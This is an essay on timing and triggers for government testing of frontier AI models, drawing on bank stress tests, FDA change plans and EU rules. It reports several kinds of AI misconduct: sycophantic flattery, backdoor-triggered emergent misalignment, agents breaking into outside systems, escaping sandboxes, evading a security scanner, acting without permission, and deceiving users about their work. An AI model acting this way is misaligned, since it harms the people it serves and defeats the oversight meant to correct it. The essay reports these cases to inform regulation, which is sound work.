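Updates can change a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, agreed with poor decisions and encouraged anger or impulsiveness, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the product was called GPT-4o throughout.

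OpenAI explained the cause the following week in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In post-training, a developer scores a model's answers and trains the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People tend to like agreeable answers, and the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also made several other improvements at the same time. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had made the model more sycophantic.

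The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had no score to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

A regulator's full evaluation would probably have missed the problem as well. Tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons don't measure flattery, and the faulty version was in full use for only a few days, so a yearly or even monthly test would most likely have fallen before or after it. The fault came to light because millions of people were using the model. The quick repair is a point in favour of the existing arrangement, in which developers can undo a change within a day if the model runs on their own servers.

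### Fine-tuning with unexpected effects

The sycophantic update came from the developer, which could watch the result. But customers can also fine-tune many models, and research since 2025 has found that narrow fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in areas the customer never considered.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was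 about 6 percent.

In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned the intention implied by the examples and applied it elsewhere.

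The most troubling variant for a regulator is one in which the model was fine-tuned on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present. That rate fell below 0.1 percent when the phrase was absent, so an evaluator who didn't know it would almost certainly have passed the model.

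Later work suggested that the effect was more general. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. An expanded version of the original research, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

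The danger should not be exaggerated, because most of these datasets were harmful by design and few customers would train a model on bad medical advice. Rates also vary a lot by model. After the same training on insecure code, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder gave misaligned answers to only about 5 percent of the selected questions. The damage can also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

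Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of its resistance. A safeguard test on the original model is therefore weak evidence of how a fine-tuned copy will behave. Testing every copy would be impractical, and it would probably take less work to test what the developer's fine-tuning service allows customers to do.

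### How much a typical update changes

These cases drew attention because they were dramatic, so a regulator who planned around them alone might order far too many tests. There is fairly good evidence that most updates change little, at least in general capability.

Epoch AI's table contains 19 cases in which a developer released a new version of a model under a name that differed only by a date. The new version's score differed from the previous one's by a median of 2.8 points, about as much as the leading score rises in ten weeks. Eight changes were smaller than two points, and four were declines. Only two cases had old and new versions whose 90 percent intervals did not overlap: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 149.2 to 155.2 between April and August 2026. Requiring separate intervals is a demanding standard, so some of the other 17 changes may well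 have been real, but the index was too imprecise to confirm them.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of successive versions, tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, but every number in the test was prime. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so neither was really working out the answer. In a later edition of the study, with both kinds of number and a request to reason step by step, accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. Chen and colleagues attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to follow that request. The update had changed how the model responded to a prompt,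 but it's much less clear that it had removed a skill. A regulator that retested models with a single narrow benchmark could likewise mistake a change in behavior for a loss or gain in ability.

Broad averages, in turn, can hide a large change in one skill. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1, and its ECI score was 3.7 points higher. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 76.3 to 80 percent, while its score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, tripled from 17.6 to 52.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Similarly, on one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos 5.2 found 14.4 percent more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2 percent more than Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's other evaluations of this skill, Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5, Mediasat notes.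 The measured change in a model depends heavily on the test, and a regulator will care mostly about tests of dangerous skills, which make up a small part of a general index.

A stable capability score also does not measure behaviour. GPT-4o is the steadiest model in the table, with scores of 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4 for its three 2024 versions, yet OpenAI had to withdraw its spring 2025 update. Anthropic's report on its November models is more encouraging. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did as well as or better than its other recent models on most measures of alignment, the company says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. They may have done worse on the remaining measures, and a regulator would want to see those results.

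Small changes can also add up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026. The company called the step from 4.7 to 4.8 "modest but tangible", The Decoder reports. The four versions' ECI scores were 155.0, 155.9, 157.7 and 161.6. Each version's interval overlaps with that of the version before, but the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 don't overlap. A regulator who compared each version only with the one before could have found no clear change at any step, and within six months would have been relying on a test of a much weaker model.

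## When an AI model should first be tested

A bank is already in business when the Federal Reserve first stress-tests it, but a new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, so its first test has to come earlier. A regulator could require that test before public release, before the developer's own staff start using the model, or while the model is still in training. Events in 2026 support starting during training, with a narrower test than the model needs before release.

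| Time of the first test | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Attacks or escapes while the developer trains and evaluates the model | The model is unfinished, so a low score proves little |
| Before use inside the company | Damage through employees' accounts, code and internal systems | Some faults appear only in long, real tasks |
| Before public release | Misuse by outsiders, and faults that affect customers | Too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company |

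Developers' own policies already spread tests over this period. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The first version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about it. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power.) Under that rule, a model trained with ten times the effective compute of its tested predecessor would pass three doublings, and so have at least three tests, before it was finished.

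The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its safeguards to two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. To follow the second rule, OpenAI has to test models during development so that it knows when one has reached the Critical level.

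The legal requirements apply mainly after a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The company's own rules therefore govern most of what happens before release.

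### Government testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute has focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide, and acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems.

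*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. A developer can therefore decide whether, when and for how long the institute gets a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It adds that the White House had reportedly asked both companies to let US officials test new models first.

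NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the US government reversed that policy in October. The institute then began testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In August he had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Federal Reserve would find it hard to run a voluntary stress test, since the banks with most to hide could opt out.

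CAISI, the American institute, also works through agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and have renegotiated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The new agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

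In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the administration had finalised the details by early August. It kept them confidential. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

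The government has had more leverage than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both happened while officials were still preparing the review. A developer who has seen this happen to a competitor may not see a 30-day review as entirely voluntary.

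Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, adds that the developer's employees have limited use of a model while the government reviews it, so the review also delays full internal use. Models with openly published weights are exempt. That exemption is hard to defend on grounds of timing, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the test before release is the last one that could lead a regulator to stop an open model.

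### Which version the government tests

On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 25 days earlier. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The finding is good evidence of the model's tendencies but weaker evidence about the product customers received.

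Removing the filters suits a capability test but leaves the filters untested. A regulator would need access to two versions, one without safeguards and one set up as customers will use it. The second may not exist until shortly before launch.

The regulator would also need to know whether the developer released the same weights it had tested. The developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and another hash of the released weights. If the hashes matched, the capability results would apply directly to the released model. Otherwise, the developer would have to explain how it had changed the model since the test. This check would take almost no effort, and it would show whether the tested and released weights were the same, which outsiders can't currently determine for most government tests.

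### How long testers have

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had also become less thorough.

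When a journalist asked about the report the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the company's new Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on how it evaluates them. That is only a partial answer, because a rule requiring safeguards for dangerous models works only if testers have enough time to identify those models.

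A shorter test isn't always worse. A developer can run thousands of automated questions overnight, and evaluators had few such tools during GPT-4's six months of testing. But people who try to break a model's safeguards need time to learn how it behaves, and experts need time to judge whether its advice on a biological experiment would work. Spending matters too. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests may understate a model's cyber skills, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Test reports should therefore give both the computing budget and the number of days.

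Evaluators have had longer when they examined a developer's systems from inside. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 reviewing OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to host six people from the evaluator Apollo Research for four months, with access to unreleased models and training checkpoints.

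The American limit of 30 days falls between these periods. It is about three-fifths of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A developer could run its own final tests during the review, so the review needn't delay a release by the full 30 days, but a much longer review of every model would be hard to sustain.

### Why the first test should come before release

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents internally at the time, so a government review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

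The incident also complicates the case for early testing, because the test itself created the danger. The AI Security Institute, a government tester, faces the same problem. In 122 test runs over four days in late July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek reports, although it identified no resulting harm. A regulator should therefore first check whether the developer's training and testing environment can contain a new model. A bank stress test carries no comparable risk, because the regulator only simulates the recession.

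Trouble during training continued after July. OpenAI tightened its containment after the Hugging Face break-in, but on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. A regulator would need a control like this to act on an early test.

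OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another OpenAI model that caused problems in internal use. The model can work by itself for very long periods. During one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

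Earlier models had usually given up when they hit such barriers, and OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed the new model's persistence. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that covers the whole course of a task. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

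This supports requiring a test before internal use, but it also suggests that such a test may miss faults. The model had already passed the tests OpenAI had at the time. The fault came to light because a limited group used the model under close monitoring, and the company was willing to withdraw access. A regulator could require the same sequence, with a short test before any employee uses a model for practical work, then a period of restricted use. The developer would have to report any incidents from that period before widening access.

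### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says this documentation should ideally be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify decisions to train a model as well as to deploy it.

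Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how OpenAI's version would work. The training team makes a case that the run is safe, covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case, that triggers a plan to pause every run the flaw affects.

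These procedures are sensible, and the dissent is especially useful because it makes someone responsible for finding fault. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls them a good aspirational list but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would matter for timing because a blocked attempt is the earliest warning a developer is likely to get.

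By November OpenAI had organised its own process around three stages: research, use by employees and public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

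They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the progress since late 2024 has come from such reasoning, so a first test triggered by perplexity alone could come long after a model acquired dangerous skills.

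### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week that it published its guidelines on training. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done for the user, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

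In this case, testing before public release worked. OpenAI found the fault and acted on it before any customer had the model. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra probably made the decision easier, because "worse than the model we already sell" is a clearer standard than "too deceptive". The outcome was much better than with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for the fault that users later found.

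But OpenAI had commercial reasons to stop this release. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A developer has less reason to hold back a model when its dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, also makes it more useful. A government test would add the most in that situation. The release gate also couldn't have prevented the escape of 20 September, which involved a different model that was still in training.

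### Unfinished models and delayed releases

A model usually becomes more capable as training continues, so a model that passes a test at an early checkpoint may fail it later. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten runs at an earlier checkpoint and in six of ten at a later one. If models failed the test by completing the attack in at least half their runs, only the later checkpoint would have failed. The developer may also add tools or a better harness before release.

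A regulator can allow for later gains by setting a lower threshold during training. If a developer's earlier models typically gained 30 percentage points between the early test and release, a limit of 50 percent at release implies a warning level of 20 percent at the early test. This margin would be rough and produce some false alarms, but a high score on an unfinished model is still informative because the finished model will rarely be much weaker. A model with a low early score should still get a full evaluation later.

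Early tests can also be narrower. A model in training can't help a stranger make a biological weapon unless someone steals it, so most tests of misuse can wait until the developer plans to give outsiders access. Hacking skill and attempts to escape or deceive monitors matter as soon as the model can run code. Testing for these repeatedly during training would take less work than repeating the full evaluation, and it would cover the dangers that appeared in July and September.

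Delay is the more serious objection. Blaze Media argues that a 30-day wait gives China time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them. OpenAI's experience shows that safety measures can slow a company down. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls a "hidden operational tax". A pause can also delay safety research, so OpenAI moved that work to its newly secured systems first.

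The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that requiring models to pass tests before release may do less harm than critics fear. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A developer can also provide some of a model's benefits early, as Anthropic did in April when it gave selected partners its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before others got access.

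A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying training. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complains it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. If every domestic developer faced the same testing requirements, a cautious one would lose less ground to its rivals, although foreign competitors would still gain.

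Unpredictable delays do more damage than delays a company can plan for. De Mooy recommends publishing fixed time limits and the capability thresholds that trigger a review, while keeping the most sensitive tests classified. She points out that export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption key length, for example. Banks know months in advance when their test will start and when the results will arrive. Given the same notice, an AI developer could schedule a launch around a 30-day review, but it can't plan for a 19-day shutdown under criteria it has never seen.

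## What should trigger a new test after a change

Bank supervisors can order a new capital plan or an extra stress test between the scheduled ones, but they rarely need to. An AI regulator would have to consider a new test after almost every update. It could look for changes in a model's training, skills, users or safeguards, but no single one of these would identify every update that needs a test. It would also have to compare each new version with the last fully evaluated one, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

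### Exceptions to the bank calendar

The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule introducing the stress capital buffer, *Regulations Q, Y, and YY*, allows the Board to demand a new capital plan and recalculate a bank's buffer after a material change in its business. The bank must also submit a new plan on its own initiative within 30 days if its risk profile, finances or corporate structure have changed materially since its last one. Until the Board has dealt with the new plan, the bank generally needs permission to pay dividends or buy back shares, which protects its capital and gives it a reason to answer supervisors' questions quickly. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "material", so the bank and the Board have to use their judgement.

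The Board left the expected effects of planned mergers out of the buffer calculation, partly to avoid counting them twice, because a merger changes the bank's ordinary capital ratio as soon as it is complete. Suppose a bank with $60 billion of CET1 and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets buys a lender with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the deal adds no capital. The bank's ratio falls from 12 to 10 percent that day, without a new test. Recalculating the buffer matters mainly when the new loans would lose more in a recession than the bank's old ones, since the old buffer would then be too low. AI evaluations have no such automatic adjustment, so an AI regulator would depend much more on its triggers for new tests.

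The Board can also recalculate a buffer because the test result was wrong. In 2025 it reduced Morgan Stanley's requirement in response to the bank's objections to the test, not because the bank's business had changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) includes two adjustments in line with that decision, so one bank's appeal seems to have improved the next test. An AI regulator needs the same option, since a faulty benchmark or a badly configured harness can make a result worthless even if the model stays the same.

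### The second stress test of 2020

The pandemic led to the most important departure from the annual calendar. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. In April, before the banks had their results, actual unemployment reached nearly 15 percent.

The Federal Reserve completed the regular test in June and added a rough analysis of three possible recessions, with peak unemployment of 15.6 to 19.5 percent. It also told large banks to submit new capital plans, capped their dividends and suspended share repurchases. In September it published two new scenarios, which it applied to the banks' balance sheets as of 30 June. It released the results on 18 December. In the harsher scenario, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.2 to 9.6 percent, well above the minimum. The Federal Reserve left the existing buffers in place.

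The extra test was no faster than a regular one. Its results came nearly six months after the balance-sheet date and eight months after the jump in unemployment. The Federal Reserve dealt with the immediate danger by limiting dividends and repurchases, without waiting for the extra test. An AI regulator should likewise be able to restrict a model first and test it afterwards, because at the recent pace the lead in general AI capability changes about five times in eight months.

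### When banks recheck their own models

Banks use thousands of statistical models, for example to estimate which borrowers will default. For 15 years the main American guidance on checking these models was a 2011 supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. It told banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes, which means that qualified people who didn't build the model confirm it still works.

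Three banking agencies replaced that letter in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lets the timing of validation vary with the model's purpose and the "frequency and scope of model changes", among other factors. A bank judges how material a model is by what it uses the model for and how much business depends on it. The bank may only list and monitor an immaterial model, but it should check a material one rigorously.

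The guidance also covers two situations that are common in AI. If a bank wants to use an existing model for a new purpose, it should consider further analysis even though the model is unchanged. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI regulator could adopt both ideas with little change.

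But the guidance is not binding, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that builds a customer-service agent on a frontier model must therefore decide for itself which updates call for a new check. The agencies may have been right not to apply a framework for credit scoring to such models, but these are the models for which it is hardest to decide when to check.

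### A numerical threshold for a material change

The Federal Reserve has been much more precise about changes to its stress test models. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed the threshold described earlier, a change of 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) in any one bank's projected CET1 ratio, or 10 on average. KPMG explains that the Federal Reserve would measure a model change's effect using the previous year's scenario and data, and would average the size of the movements across all the banks. The final rules probably kept these figures, since they closely follow the proposal.

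When the scenario and data are the same, any difference in the results must come from the models. An AI regulator should likewise run the old and new versions of a model through the same tests, with the same harness and reasoning effort. If the developer changed the harness as well, the regulator could test the new version with both harnesses to see how much each change contributed.

The average measures the size of each bank's change, regardless of whether its ratio rises or falls. Suppose a change raises one bank's ratio by 15 basis points and lowers another's by 15. An ordinary average would be zero, but the average size of the movement is 15 basis points, so the change is material. Such mixed effects are plausible. According to Risk.net's *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*, the model changes proposed for 2026 would have raised banks' stressed capital ratios by 29 basis points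 on average, while the smaller banks in the test would have fared worse. An AI update could similarly improve a model's hacking and weaken its chemistry, leaving its average score unchanged.

SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, and other industry bodies asked the Federal Reserve to invite public comment on all model changes (SIFMA, 2026). That would prevent disputes about which changes are material and stop a series of changes just below the materiality threshold from escaping scrutiny. It would also make every minor correction wait for public comment. Because AI developers update models so often, a regulator could ask for notice of every change but reserve tests for those that might matter.

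The Federal Reserve has also softened the effect of large changes by phasing them in. Federal Reserve (2019) set out this policy for highly material changes, and the 2026 test fully applies a change that the 2025 test applied only in part. Phasing in makes sense for capital requirements, because a sudden increase can disrupt a bank's lending. An AI regulator shouldn't phase in changes to tests for dangerous skills. If a better test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator needs to count that result in full immediately.

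### The EU's triggers for AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has some of the most detailed triggers for new AI evaluations. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

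A developer that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model with systemic risk in the EU. It also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The developer chooses these points and has to justify them in its safety framework. It can base them on time, stage of development, user access, the computing power used to train the model or generate its answers, or the tools and permissions the model has. This flexibility suits a varied industry, but it also lets a developer set its trigger points too far apart. The European AI Office, which oversees these models, needs to examine the trigger points as carefully as the test results.

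The Code's second trigger depends on the argument for a model's safety. Each developer gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The cause could be further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a different pattern of use or a serious incident. It could also be a better evaluation method that suggests the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

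When the developer itself plans such a change, it must complete a new full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. The rule is strong because it covers gains that happen without new training. If someone publishes a harness that makes an old model much better at hacking, the developer's explanation may no longer hold, even though the weights are the same. The rule's weakness is that the developer decides whether its own explanation still holds. California's frontier AI law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, which leaves room for a similar dispute over which changes count.

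Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that meets the last condition also doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators.

To use this exemption, a developer must expect the new model to create no materially different route to harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would make the new model more dangerous. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, although models already on the market when the Code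 appeared can also qualify.

The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that a regulator already understands, but it is riskier for the next model in a series. Lightweight benchmarks can miss a skill that takes days of work to draw out, and a model that underperforms on tests could qualify because of its low scores. The reference model also does not need to have had outside testing, so a developer could compare each model with the previous one and qualify every time with a minor gain. Requiring a reference model that independent evaluators have tested would largely remove that problem.

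### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a developer's legal duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can instead use one third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The company's duties cover only its modification.

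The one-third rule excludes almost all ordinary fine-tuning. A common approximation for training compute is:

Training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens (short pieces of text) each. Training on these 3 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly two million times less than the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

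The rule is defensible as a way to assign legal responsibility. It spares thousands of small companies duties designed for the largest developers, and few of those companies could carry out a frontier evaluation anyway. But it would be a very poor trigger for a new test, because a regulator can infer little about the effect of training from the resources it used. The original developer is in a better position to check customers' datasets for obvious attempts to remove safeguards.

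### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often decides in advance whether a change to a medical device will need a new application. Under a 2022 law, the maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and can then make the planned changes without applying again. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part of the plan includes pass marks that each new version must meet.

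For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95 percent of collapsed lungs in a separate set of images and to raise no more false alarms than the authorised version. If the new version passes, the maker can release it; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. A change that lets the program look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan, because it would give the program a new purpose.

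An AI developer and a regulator could agree on similar plans for routine updates. A plan might cover post-training meant to improve a model's tone or factual accuracy, provided the developer doesn't change the model's tools or safeguards. The new version would have to stay within agreed limits on tests of hacking, deception and sycophancy. The developer would know the conditions before it started work, and the regulator wouldn't have to judge every update from scratch.

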